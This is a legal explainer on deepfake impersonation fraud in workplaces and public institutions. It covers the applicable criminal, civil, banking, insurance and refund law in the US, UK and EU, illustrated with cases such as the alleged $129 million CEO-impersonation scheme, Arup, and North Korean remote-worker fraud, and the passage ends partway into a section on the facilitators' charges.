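# Legal safeguards against deepfake impersonation in workplaces and public institutions: what existing laws cover and what they miss

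## What a deepfake impersonation is and which kinds of law can apply

A deepfake is a realistic video, image or audio recording, made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI), that falsely shows a person saying or doing something. It is one kind of synthetic media, which includes anything that AI generates or alters, whether or not it deceives anyone. Impersonation means presenting oneself, or a fabricated recording, as a particular real person. Fraudsters did this by letter, telephone and email long before AI, and many still do. A deepfake adds a face or voice that the person being deceived already knows. In workplaces and public institutions, impersonators have used deepfakes to obtain payments, discredit colleagues and speak in the name of officials. Several branches of law apply to this conduct, and each covers part of it.

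Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, trace the word to November 2017, when a Reddit user published fabricated sexual content made by face-swapping. About 95% of the 659 academic papers in which they found definitions treated deepfakes as a means of deception. Not all legal definitions follow that usage. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, covers imitations of objects, places and events as well as people, provided the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interpreted the definition to include realistic people who do not exist but plausibly could. The everyday word suggests malice, as the law firm Reed Smith observes, while the Act's definition depends on resemblance. American legislatures often prefer other terms. A "digital replica" is a realistic computer-made version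 of an identifiable person's voice or appearance, and a "forged digital likeness" is a deceptive synthetic depiction of a real person. The exact wording differs between statutes, so one law can cover a clip that another does not.

### Live imitation and prepared recordings

The maker of a prepared recording can correct faults before anyone else sees or hears it, but the recording cannot answer questions. In a live imitation, software changes the impostor's face or voice during the call, so the impostor can respond when the other person hesitates. *The Deepfake Playbook for Counsel* (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026), a guide for company lawyers, lists this ability to adapt among the features that make deepfakes dangerous to organisations.

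Generating deepfakes live has reduced their quality. For *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025), researchers built live video fakes to test a detection method and, despite considerable effort, could not match the quality of fakes processed afterwards. This is little reassurance for an employee on a video call, because people now do badly at recognising fakes even when the videos are prepared in advance and they have time to study them. In *DF26* (2026), participants could replay each video up to ten times but recognised only 52.6% of the fakes in a new collection, barely better than guessing. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two comparable collections.

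Listeners did somewhat better in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of 1,768 people in which a typical participant judged about 67% of the audio clips correctly. They were worse at recognising genuine speech than at spotting most kinds of fake. Either error can lead to a legal dispute, such as when a clerk pays an impostor or a manager disregards an authentic recording of misconduct.

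A live call also leaves less evidence, and there is nothing online to take down. *SENTRY* (2026), a paper on screening telephone calls for cloned voices, describes a fraudulent call as a stream with no file to examine, so the money is gone before anyone could analyse a recording. Unless somebody recorded the call, the victim has to prove the imitation from memory and from telephone and bank records.

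### The people and organisations involved

Six roles recur in these cases:

- The person imitated is the one whose face or voice the deepfake copies.
- The person or institution deceived believes the deepfake and acts on it.
- The maker produces the deepfake, alone or with others who present it to the target.
- The tool provider is the company that supplies the software.
- The intermediary is a platform, telephone carrier or other service that hosts or carries a deepfake somebody else made.
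- The employer or agency is the organisation where the harm occurs.

One party can hold more than one of these roles. The engineering firm Arup was both employer and victim when an employee transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. An employer can also cause harm. Lee and colleagues describe a human resources team that disciplines an employee over a recording that later proves to be synthetic. The employer is the institution deceived, and the employee is the person imitated. The employee may have a claim against the employer as well as the maker of the recording.

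In an Italian fraud in early 2025, one person was imitated and another paid. Fraudsters imitated the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to scam business leaders. Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman and former president of the football club Inter, sent almost €1 million to a foreign account. Police found and froze the money, according to Reuters' *Italian police freeze cash from AI-voice scam that targeted business leaders* (2025), and the news agency ANSA (2025) reported that two foreign citizens were under investigation. Crosetto filed his own police report. In a public post reproduced in L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*, he welcomed the recovery of money taken "using my falsified voice and my name".

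Moratti lost a known sum, and returning it would make up for the loss. Crosetto had paid nothing, so he had no money to recover from the frozen account. American federal law would probably also treat the two men differently. Restitution, meaning repayment by a convicted offender, is generally limited to victims who suffered physical injury or lost property through the crime (Congressional Research Service, 2014). A person in Crosetto's position would need a different claim, perhaps for damage to reputation or misuse of identity. Most American claims for misuse of identity rest on the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, face or voice. It is debatable whether a swindler's phone call is a commercial use.

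### What each kind of law offers the victim

The five legal responses to a deepfake differ in who has to act and what the victim can expect. The table describes the usual case for each. The rows on criminal and civil cases follow American practice.

| Kind of law | Who starts the process | What they must show | What the victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal offence | A prosecutor | Guilt beyond reasonable doubt | Sometimes restitution for financial loss |
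| Civil claim | The injured person or organisation | That the claim is more likely true than not, with a higher standard for some fraud claims | Damages, or an order to stop |
| Regulatory penalty | A government agency | A breach of a rule the agency enforces | Often no money; sometimes restitution |
| Removal duty | Usually the person depicted, by a request to a platform | That the request meets the statute's conditions | Removal of the content |
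| Labelling duty | Nobody: the duty applies before any complaint, and a public authority enforces it | That the content needed a label and had none | Information that the content is artificial |

A victim can report a crime, but only the government can open a federal criminal case, as U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases* explains. A conviction can bring prison, a fine paid to the government, and restitution. More than 90% of federal defendants plead guilty, which spares victims a trial but also means that judges in criminal cases seldom rule on how an old offence applies to a new technique.

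Restitution covers only financial losses directly related to the crime, not pain and suffering or the cost of suing to get the money back. The Department of Justice's *Restitution Process*, a guide for victims of fraud and other financial crime, calls the chance of full recovery "very low" because many offenders lack the assets to repay. Decade-old figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, show that in fiscal years 2014 to 2016 the department collected $2.9 billion in restitution and suspended collection on $100 billion because offenders could not pay.

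In a civil case, the injured party files the complaint and controls the claim. The ordinary standard of proof is a "preponderance of the evidence", which U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* defines as more likely than not. Fraud often requires "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning that the claim must be highly probable, according to EBSCO's *Standards of proof*. Finding the defendant is usually the harder obstacle. The plaintiff has to deliver the complaint to them, and Lee and colleagues warn that tracing a deepfake to its maker can be slow, expensive and incomplete. Victims therefore have reason to sue someone they can find, such as an employer, a bank, a platform or a tool provider. Because those defendants did not deceive anyone, the plaintiff has to prove that they breached a duty of their own.

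Regulators and platforms can act even when no one knows who made a deepfake. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law on intimate images, a platform must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek a civil penalty of $53,088 for each violation. That money goes to the government rather than the person depicted. According to a Reed Smith briefing for platforms, the FTC can also seek restitution and court orders.

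Labelling duties apply even earlier. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required people and organisations that use AI professionally to disclose their deepfakes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a label does not change how other laws apply to the content.

### General laws and laws on synthetic media

Fraud, harassment and defamation laws apply whatever technology the wrongdoer used, so legislatures do not have to amend them each time the software improves. Fraud is, roughly, knowingly deceiving someone to obtain money or property. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages a person's reputation. Harassment law covers abusive conduct towards a person, though definitions vary widely. Each law applies only to certain harms. For example, a fake recording that ruins a head teacher's reputation but takes no money is not ordinary financial fraud, and a deepfake of a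 finance director requesting a transfer may contain nothing defamatory about the real director.

Legislators have quickly written deepfake-specific laws to fill some of these gaps. By July 2026, 49 states had such a law, and 87% of the laws dated from 2024 or later (Ryan, 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*). This count overstates how much the laws help workplace victims. Forty-eight states had laws on pornographic deepfakes and 33 had laws on political ones, but neither kind is likely to help a company that has paid an impostor.

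Other statutes deal with likeness more broadly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice and extends liability to some technology whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice without permission. California's statutes on digital replicas are narrower and protect performers. By September 2026, states were increasingly adopting civil and criminal liability for AI content that replicates a person's identity, according to the law firm Wiley's article *Is This Real?*. Tool providers and intermediaries may face more liability. The policy firm MultiState expected 2026 bills on non-consensual deepfakes to cover generative AI platforms, payment processors and hosting services.

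Laws aimed at synthetic content restrict speech, so they risk violating the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Fraud laws mostly avoid this risk because they punish taking property by deceit. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal court permanently blocked a California law on election deepfakes because it restricted protected speech according to content, viewpoint and speaker. The judge held that California could have written a narrower law against false speech that causes legally recognised harm, such as voter intimidation. California has appealed. Under this reasoning, a law limited to specific harms is more likely to survive a court challenge but covers fewer deepfakes.

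### Federal and state law in the United States

Congress and the states can each legislate on deepfakes, and a single deepfake phone call can violate both federal and state law. Federal prosecutors can charge wire fraud, which covers schemes to take money by electronic communication across state lines. Most civil claims, including defamation and the right of publicity, come from state law, and each state has its own criminal code. An impersonated employee's remedy can therefore depend on where the employee lives or where the harm occurred.

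There is still little federal law written for deepfakes. Graham (2024) reported in *Deepfakes* that no comprehensive federal statute banned or regulated them as of June 2024. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, enacted in May 2025, covers only intimate images. The NO FAKES Act of 2026 would create a federal right against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it in June 2026, but Congress has not enacted it.

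Federal law can also block state claims. Section 230, a federal statute on online services, limits suits that treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post, which protects many intermediaries from state-law claims. Congress could go further and override state AI laws directly, which lawyers call preemption. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) described a draft that would displace state laws on AI development for three years. The same month, Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* on negotiations to block state AI laws in return for passing several federal measures, including the NO FAKES Act. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the debate was continuing in December. Depending on its drafting, a preemption law confined to AI development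 might leave fraud and defamation law untouched, but it could put state duties on tool providers in doubt.

### Four questions for every case

Cases that fall under such different laws can be compared by asking what happened, which law applied, what that law missed, and who bore the loss. The facts come first because small differences, such as whether money moved or whether the impostor was live on the call, determine which claims are available. Liability and loss are separate questions because a court may convict the deepfake's maker and order full restitution, but the employer may still never recover the money because the maker has spent it. Loss allocation rules determine who bears a loss when the wrongdoer cannot be made to pay. In a workplace fraud, these rules may be in a bank contract or an insurance policy that does not mention AI.

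## Company money sent to imitation executives and lawyers

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit. They allege that the three men and their associates used AI to imitate chief executives and outside lawyers, and tricked employees into wiring more than $129 million of their companies' money. Spanish authorities arrested Soall on 17 June and Hazan on 5 August, and UK authorities arrested Sheetrit on 7 September, according to the Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). Extradition requests for all three were pending at the time of the announcement.

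Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations at trial. Sheetrit's lawyers said that he "has no connection to this matter" (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*). They described him as a businessman who advises clients on cybersecurity and argued that this work alone cannot establish his involvement. Soall's lawyers did not immediately reply to the Associated Press (ABC News, 2026, *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys*). It was unclear whether Hazan had a lawyer.

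### From the first email to the wire transfer

The group allegedly looked for employees, usually in accounting, who could approve a large wire transfer. It typically contacted them first with a message sent through an electronic signature service. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes one such message from the indictment, which an employee of a New York investment firm received on 8 October 2024. The message appeared to come from the chief executive, included a nondisclosure agreement and named an outside lawyer for the employee to call about a confidential deal.

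The group also tried to arrange phone or video calls. Prosecutors say the conspirators used AI on these calls to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The fake chief executive referred the employee to the lawyer, who was another conspirator and eventually told the employee where to send the money. According to Brinsa, the group generally used the identities of real attorneys, often at one of the world's 50 largest firms, so an employee who looked up the name would probably have found a match.

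The fake lawyer also gave the employee a reason not to consult anyone else. Soall, who allegedly posed mainly as British lawyers, kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call". It said that the takeover target was publicly listed, so "confidentiality is a greater priority", and mentioned insider trading. If the employee asked whether any colleague had signed the same agreement, the scripted answer was that none had yet.

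The money went to accounts in nine countries, including the United States, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, Singapore and China, according to Li (2026), in *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*. The conspirators then allegedly converted it to cryptocurrency and shared it out. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six losses:

| Company | Alleged loss |
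|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

These add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the press release does not mention any recovery of the money.

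The New York firm kept its money because its operations department stopped a $2.85 million transfer that an employee had already authorised, according to Edelson (2026) in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. Brinsa also reads the indictment as stating that the back office stopped the wire, but Kapko counts the firm among those that lost money. The indictment gives no reason for the intervention.

### Why prosecutors did not need a deepfake law

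Kapko lists the indictment's seven counts: one of wire fraud, one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, two of money laundering, one of conspiracy to commit money laundering, and two of aggravated identity theft. None of these offences is defined in terms of AI. The maximum sentence is 104 years in prison, with 20 years for each of the five fraud and laundering counts and two years for each identity theft count.

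To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must show that the defendant took part in a scheme to obtain money or property through a false statement important enough to influence the victim. They must also show that the defendant intended to defraud and that someone used an interstate or international electronic communication to carry out the scheme. In this case the false statement is the claim to be the chief executive or the lawyer, which can be made in an email as well as with a cloned voice. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a voice was synthetic, so the charge could still succeed if a jury decided that Soall had read his script in his own voice.

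Charging a general fraud offence should also make extradition easier. Spain and the United Kingdom normally extradite people only for conduct that is also a crime under their own laws, and fraud is a crime in both countries whether or not those laws mention deepfakes. The location of the fraud could cause more difficulty. Courts generally presume that American statutes apply only within the United States, so in the case of the British financial technology company, prosecutors may have to show that communications through the United States were central to the scheme.

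Aggravated identity theft adds a separate punishment for using a real person's identity to commit certain other crimes. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the defendant must knowingly transfer, possess or use another person's means of identification, without lawful authority, in relation to one of the felonies on a statutory list. The U.S. Code (2022) includes wire fraud on that list. A conviction brings a mandatory two years in prison, served after any sentence for the underlying felony.

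Hazan and Sheetrit are also charged with identity theft, although prosecutors say they mainly laundered the proceeds. To convict them on those counts, prosecutors would probably have to show that the two helped the impersonators or are responsible for what their fellow conspirators did.

### Whether a cloned voice is a "means of identification"

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 105-318* (1998), which predates today's voice cloning by decades, defines a means of identification as "any name or number" that can identify a specific individual, alone or with other information. Its examples include names, social security numbers and "unique biometric data, such as fingerprint, voice print, retina or iris image", along with any "other unique physical representation".

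Prosecutors could argue that a cloned voice fits the last two phrases because it is meant to make a listener identify one particular person and is built from recordings of that person's voice. A defendant could reply, with good reason, that a voice print usually means a stored measurement that a machine uses to recognise a speaker, while a clone is new audio that may not match the original closely enough to pass such a test. The definition also begins with names and numbers, so a court might read the biometric examples as data of a similar kind. If a criminal statute is still ambiguous after a court has tried every other means of interpreting it, the court should choose the reading that favours the defendant.

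A court would have little reason to decide the question in this case, because the conspirators allegedly used the names of real executives and lawyers, and a name is the first example in the definition. The question would matter if a caller said only "it's me" in a cloned voice and let the employee supply the name. Even then, prosecutors might not need to rely on the voice. The definition, as the FTC reproduces it, also covers electronic addresses and telecommunication identifying information, so a faked email address or caller number could qualify.

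A bigger gap is that the federal offence of aggravated identity theft does not cover invented people. The identity must belong to "another person", and since *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009) prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant knew it did. A fraudster who invents a lawyer and gives him a synthetic face commits wire fraud, but not aggravated identity theft.

In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court narrowed the offence in a different way. David Dubin managed a company that billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for psychological testing. The company overstated the tester's qualifications and gained about $338, according to Midpage's *Dubin v. United States* (2023). Prosecutors added an identity theft charge because the claim contained the patient's Medicaid number. The Court rejected the charge, holding that a defendant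 "uses" an identity in relation to another crime only when the use is at the crux of what makes the conduct criminal. The use itself must be fraudulent or deceptive, according to Willamette Law Online's *Dubin v. United States* (2023). Dubin had lied about how the patient received a service, not about who the patient was.

An imitation chief executive passes this test much more easily, because the deception is about who is calling. Since *Dubin*, courts have allowed the charge to proceed against defendants accused of acting in someone else's name. In *United States v. Haynes* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey refused to dismiss an identity theft count against a tax preparer. Prosecutors accused him of using another person's details without consent to file false returns and of signing documents on that person's behalf, according to Midpage's summary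 of the case. A judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan also refused to dismiss ten such counts in *Opinion and Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Counts 11-20*. Both rulings came before trial, so they show only that prosecutors could proceed.

Defendants could still use *Dubin* when a deepfake is incidental to a fraud. If a real finance director lied about a company's profits in a video narrated in a colleague's cloned voice, the fraud would be the lie about profits. The colleague's identity might be as incidental to that fraud as the patient's number was to Dubin's.

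### Arup and the loss that remained

Even a successful prosecution may not recover the money. Arup lost about $25 million at its Hong Kong office in January 2024. *Deepfakes-as-a-Service Meets State Laws* (Lee and Loring, 2026) reports that the imitation colleagues on the video call included the chief financial officer, and that the employee made 15 transfers before anyone discovered the fraud. The employee was at first suspicious of the message proposing a secret transaction, Hong Kong police said in February 2024, but the familiar faces on the call removed the doubt.

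The thieves deceived the employee but did not break into Arup's bank account. A bank must follow its customer's instructions, and under the common law of Hong Kong, as in England, it may normally charge the customer for a payment that an authorised employee requested. Arup could sue the holders of the receiving accounts for whatever remained in them, but such accounts are often empty by the time a victim identifies them, and the holders may be people whom the thieves paid or tricked into lending their names. If the police recover nothing and no insurer pays, the company bears the loss.

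### What American banks owe the payer

A company in the United States would be in a similar position. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted, governs wire transfers between businesses and their banks. The federal law that protects consumers from unauthorised electronic transfers does not apply to a company's wire transfers.

Under Article 4A, a payment order counts as the company's own if the company authorised it or is responsible for it under the law of agency. An employee with authority to send $3 million still has that authority when a fraudster tricks them into using it. The bank may therefore debit the company's account and need not refund the money.

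The company might argue that the employee had exceeded a limit or skipped a second approval. Under Article 4A, it is still bound if the bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on, such as a code, a token or approval by two people. The company can avoid this only by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who had obtained access through a source under its control. That exception protects some victims of hackers, but not a company whose own finance manager placed the order.

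After the bank has carried out the transfer, a company can usually cancel it only if the banks involved agree. Courts also tend to reject negligence claims that would divide the loss differently than Article 4A does.

The payer can try suing the bank that received the money, but *Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* (2025) shows how hard that is. In 2018, fraudsters emailed Studco, a building products maker, posing as its steel supplier and giving new account details. Studco sent about $559,000 in four payments to an account at 1st Advantage. The payments named the supplier, but the account belonged to an unconnected individual. The credit union's software issued warnings about mismatched names, but nobody reviewed them. A trial judge ordered the credit union to repay Studco.

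The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit reversed that judgment. Article 4A allows the receiving institution to rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number refer to different people. The court required actual knowledge and held that the credit union had no duty to look for mismatches. The court was interpreting Virginia's version of Article 4A, so courts elsewhere can disagree, although the wording is largely uniform.

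The rule is defensible because banks process huge numbers of payments automatically, and stopping every one with a misspelt name would make transfers slower and more expensive. The payer also obtained the account number and could have checked it. But the rule exposes a bank to more legal risk if it reads its warnings than if it ignores them.

The *Studco* argument may not be available in a case like the New York one. If the false lawyer tells the employee to pay a shell company, and the account is in that company's name, the bank would see no mismatch.

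### When insurers refuse to pay

A company's crime insurance may not cover theft by an impostor. Lee and Loring identify the main obstacle as the "voluntary parting" exclusion, which removes cover when someone with authority over the company's property willingly hands it over, even if tricked into doing so. An employee who knowingly authorises a transfer has usually handed over the money willingly in this sense.

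The outcome of these disputes depends on the policy's wording, and the technical details of the fraud can matter. In 2014, an employee of Medidata, a New York software company, wired almost $4.8 million after receiving emails about a confidential acquisition from someone posing as the company's president and a phone call from someone posing as a lawyer. Prosecutors allege that Soall's group used much the same story ten years later, with AI. Medidata's insurer refused to pay, but a federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2018 because the policy covered computer fraud and the thieves had used code to make the company's email system display the president's name and photograph. The same policy might not cover a fraud that uses a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call, because the call changes nothing in the company's computers.

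Mississippi Silicon Holdings received only $100,000 from its insurer after employees sent about $1 million to fraudsters who had posed as a supplier by email. The company claimed under a section of its policy that covered up to $1 million for computer fraud. In 2021, another federal appeals court held that this section applied only to transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent. The $100,000 came from the section on social engineering, the insurance term for fraud that works by deceiving people.

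Limits of that size remain common. Lee and Loring give a typical range of $100,000 to $250,000 for this cover, and they advise companies to negotiate wording that stops the voluntary parting exclusion from applying to deepfake fraud. In December 2025, the insurer Coalition introduced the first explicit cover for deepfake incidents. It pays for forensic analysis, legal help with removing content and crisis communications, but these services do not replace money a company has wired to a fraudster.

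Insurance can be more likely to cover a loss when the thief is an employee, because crime policies usually cover dishonesty by employees. In one prosecution, the Justice Department alleges that senior staff at a telecommunications company kept a departed employee in the records of its American subsidiary and collected the salary from August 2020 to May 2025. When the human resources department in Malaysia asked to interview the employee by video, the defendants allegedly had an impostor use AI to appear with the employee's face. The deepfake only concealed an alleged theft that had begun years before. An insurer could treat that loss as employee theft, but not Arup's, because Arup's employee was honest and had been deceived.

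### Refund rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain has gone further than the United States in making payment firms share these losses, but mainly for individuals. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks an account holder into sending money. The scheme covers consumers, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million.

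The rules cap refunds at £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank pays the refund, usually within five business days, and recovers half from the firm that received the money. It may deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. Both accounts must be in the United Kingdom, so the scheme does not cover payments to Singapore or Dubai like those in the New York indictment.

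Larger companies have to rely on general law, which the Supreme Court made less favourable to them in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023). Fiona Philipp sent £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates after fraudsters persuaded her she was helping an official investigation. The court held that a bank has no duty to question a clear instruction from its customer. A bank can still be liable when it has reason to suspect that an employee is defrauding the company. That exception probably does not help when the employee is honest and has the authority to pay.

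European Union law currently requires banks to refund payments that the customer did not authorise. The rule normally does not cover a transfer by a deceived employee, because the employee authorised it. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check the recipient's name against the account number before sending a transfer in euros, and warn the payer if they do not match. A bank that fails to make the check can be liable for the resulting loss, although a payer who ignores the warning generally bears it. The check would have been useful to Studco, but it offers less protection against a fraudster who controls an account in the name that the employee expects to see.

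The Council of the EU and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. Its refund rules do not yet apply, because the legislation includes a transition period of more than a year after it enters into force. Under the agreement, a payment firm must refund a customer deceived by someone posing as that firm, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the firm. A company deceived by someone posing as its chief executive has no equivalent right, but it may have a better argument under a separate provision, which makes a payment firm cover customers' losses if the firm failed to put the required fraud controls in place.

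### One transfer under each set of rules

Suppose a manufacturer with 300 employees allows its finance manager to send up to $3 million without a second approval. A caller using a clone of the chief executive's voice persuades the manager to send $2 million, or the same value in pounds or euros, to a shell company's account. The thieves empty the account within hours, and nobody catches them. The table shows who would bear the loss, with variations for insurance and for a very small company. It assumes the pound is worth $1.30.

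| Rules that apply | What others would pay | What the company would lose |
|---|---|---|
| US Article 4A, no relevant insurance | Nothing | $2 million |
| US Article 4A, with a $250,000 social engineering limit | Up to $250,000 from the insurer, less any deductible | At least $1.75 million |
| UK, manufacturer with 300 employees | Nothing under the refund scheme | $2 million |
| UK, microenterprise paying a UK account | About $110,000, shared between the two payment firms | About $1.89 million |
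| EU rules now in force | Nothing, if the bank checked the name properly | $2 million |
| EU regulation once it applies | No refund for the imitation of an executive; perhaps a claim if the bank lacked required controls | $2 million, unless that claim succeeds |

The company bears most of the loss in every row. Britain and the EU designed their refund rules for people who cannot easily protect themselves, which does not describe a manufacturer with a finance department. There is a reasonable argument for treating such a company differently, since it can divide authority between employees and buy insurance. The argument is weaker for a company with eight employees, whose British refund would cover less than 6% of this loss.

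Tool providers do not appear in the table because none of these payment rules makes them responsible for a fraud committed with their software.

### A call to a number the company already had

Out-of-band verification is the control that would most obviously have interrupted the alleged scheme. It means checking a request through a separate channel whose contact details the company knew before the request arrived. Lee and colleagues recommend it for fund transfers, changes to payment details and other high-risk requests. Calling the chief executive on a number from the company's own directory qualifies, as does calling the law firm's switchboard and asking for the lawyer being impersonated. Calling the lawyer named in the email on the number provided there does not qualify, because the impostor supplied both the name and the number.

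A company that makes such calls is less likely to lose its money. Whether the calls also help its legal position after a loss depends on whom it is dealing with. They may not help against its own bank in the United States, because Article 4A makes the company responsible for an authorised payment however carefully its staff behaved. Carelessness can still weaken the company's case when thieves send an order without authority. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, had declined its bank's offer to require two people to approve each wire. Thieves then used its login details to steal $440,000, and in 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the company had to bear the loss.

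Some insurance policies cover social engineering only if an employee confirmed the request by calling a known number, so a company that skipped the call may lose even the small payout the policy allows. Written records help show that the call was made. A company may be worse off with a verification rule that staff routinely ignore than with no rule at all.

Whether a business verified a payment request can also decide which of two innocent businesses bears a loss. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer bought 20 vehicles from another and sent about $736,000 to a hacker who had taken over the seller's email account. A federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on which dealer's lack of care had contributed more to the loss. The buyer could have telephoned before paying, and the seller could have secured its email. Such disputes rarely arise when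 a fraudster imitates a company's own chief executive, because no second innocent business is involved.

Regulators have treated this kind of fraud as a matter of financial control for years. In 2018, the US Securities and Exchange Commission reported on nine public companies that had lost a total of nearly $100 million to people posing as executives and suppliers. It brought no charges, but warned that public companies must consider such frauds when they design the accounting controls already required by law. Lee and colleagues also cite a November 2024 alert from the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network about criminals who use generative AI to impersonate executives and direct payments. After these warnings, a company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen fraud using a cloned voice.

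Lee and Loring suggest that companies are increasingly open to negligence claims if they do not adopt available authentication tools, which record where a file came from or mark it as synthetic. These tools may help with a prepared video, but they are a doubtful standard of care for an ordinary phone call, which carries no such record. A callback costs less and works whether or not the voice is fake.

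An employer can also sue the employee who made the payment. Peebles Media Group, a Scottish publisher, sued a credit controller who had sent about £193,000 to fraudsters posing by email as her managing director. The bank had refunded part of the money, and the company sought the remaining £108,000 or so from her. A Scottish judge rejected the claim in 2019.

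## Job applicants who hide behind another person's identity

An impostor can also take a company's money as wages. Christina Chapman of Arizona helped North Korean IT workers pose as US residents and get remote jobs at 309 American companies and two foreign ones. The Internal Revenue Service notice *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) puts the proceeds at more than $17 million. A federal judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison in July 2025.

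The workers used the identities of 68 Americans. Employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them online in a "laptop farm" so that the workers abroad could log in through them and appear to be in the United States. She labelled each laptop with the matching employer and identity. The workers also applied unsuccessfully to two federal agencies, which WYSU (2025) names as Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service.

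American sanctions generally prohibit companies from dealing with North Korea, so North Korean IT workers cannot apply under their own names. Their government takes an estimated 85% to 90% of what they earn, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

In April 2026, a Massachusetts judge sentenced Kejia Wang, of New Jersey, to 108 months in prison, the longest sentence in these two cases. Zhenxing Wang, who hosted laptops for the same scheme, received 92 months. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, the scheme deceived more than 100 companies, used at least 80 stolen identities and generated $5 million in revenue for North Korea.

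Prosecutions have not ended the practice. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced another indictment and the seizure of about 187 devices. Otto (2026) reports in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* that the defendants allegedly held jobs at more than 70 companies and collected about $3 million. The security company CrowdStrike, which helped investigators, expected the raids to have only a limited effect.

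### Forged documents, hired faces and altered faces

Prosecutors have mostly described forged documents, although many accounts call these workers deepfake applicants. In the indictment of Zhenxing Wang and eight others, the Justice Department (2025) alleged that the group made passports, Social Security cards and driver's licences that combined stolen names with the workers' own photographs. A worker with such a photo ID needs no disguise on a video call, because their face matches the photograph. The indictment does not mention an altered face or voice.

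Other workers sent someone else to the interview. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) of 14 North Koreans, filed in Missouri, describes an American, "A.P.", who agreed to attend interviews as "M.A.", a real person whose identity the group had stolen. The starting rate was at least $100 an interview. After an Oregon software company hired "M.A." in October 2021, the group agreed to pay A.P. about $1,000 a week to keep posing as M.A. A.P. received at least $69,900 in all.

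Most evidence of altered faces comes from security researchers and employers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that North Korean workers have used live deepfakes, which let one person interview repeatedly for the same job under different identities. Another security company, ESET, found that workers replaced their own faces with those of the people they were impersonating, according to Biometric Update. Hackread's *North Korean Hackers Caught on Video Using AI Filters* describes two applicants who used the stolen identities of Mexican engineers and live face filters that visibly failed.

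Pindrop, a company that sells deepfake detection, interviewed an applicant it called "Ivan X" and identified him as an AI impostor. He reapplied eight days later with the same name and credentials but a different face, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Addressing the Threat of Fake Job Candidates*. When he dropped the call and rejoined, the deepfake had improved.

These accounts are good evidence that some applicants alter their faces on live video. They cannot show how many do, because researchers can describe only the fakes they noticed, and the accounts do not show that the workers in the Chapman or Wang cases did so. The AI Incident Database makes it easy to confuse such cases with face-swapping because it groups reports of face-altering tools, fake CVs and malware under a single entry. Prosecutors do allege face-swapping when they have evidence of it, as they did against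 the telecommunications staff accused of using an impostor to satisfy a human resources department in Malaysia.

Applicants may now be replacing deepfakes with hired stand-ins. The FBI warned in October 2026 that North Korean workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, take drug tests and provide fingerprints for them. A law that covers only synthetic media would not apply to these stand-ins.

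### What the charges cover

The three facilitators, Chapman and the two Wangs, pleaded guilty. The table lists the main charges in their cases. Two of these charges were brought only against other people or were not part of a plea.

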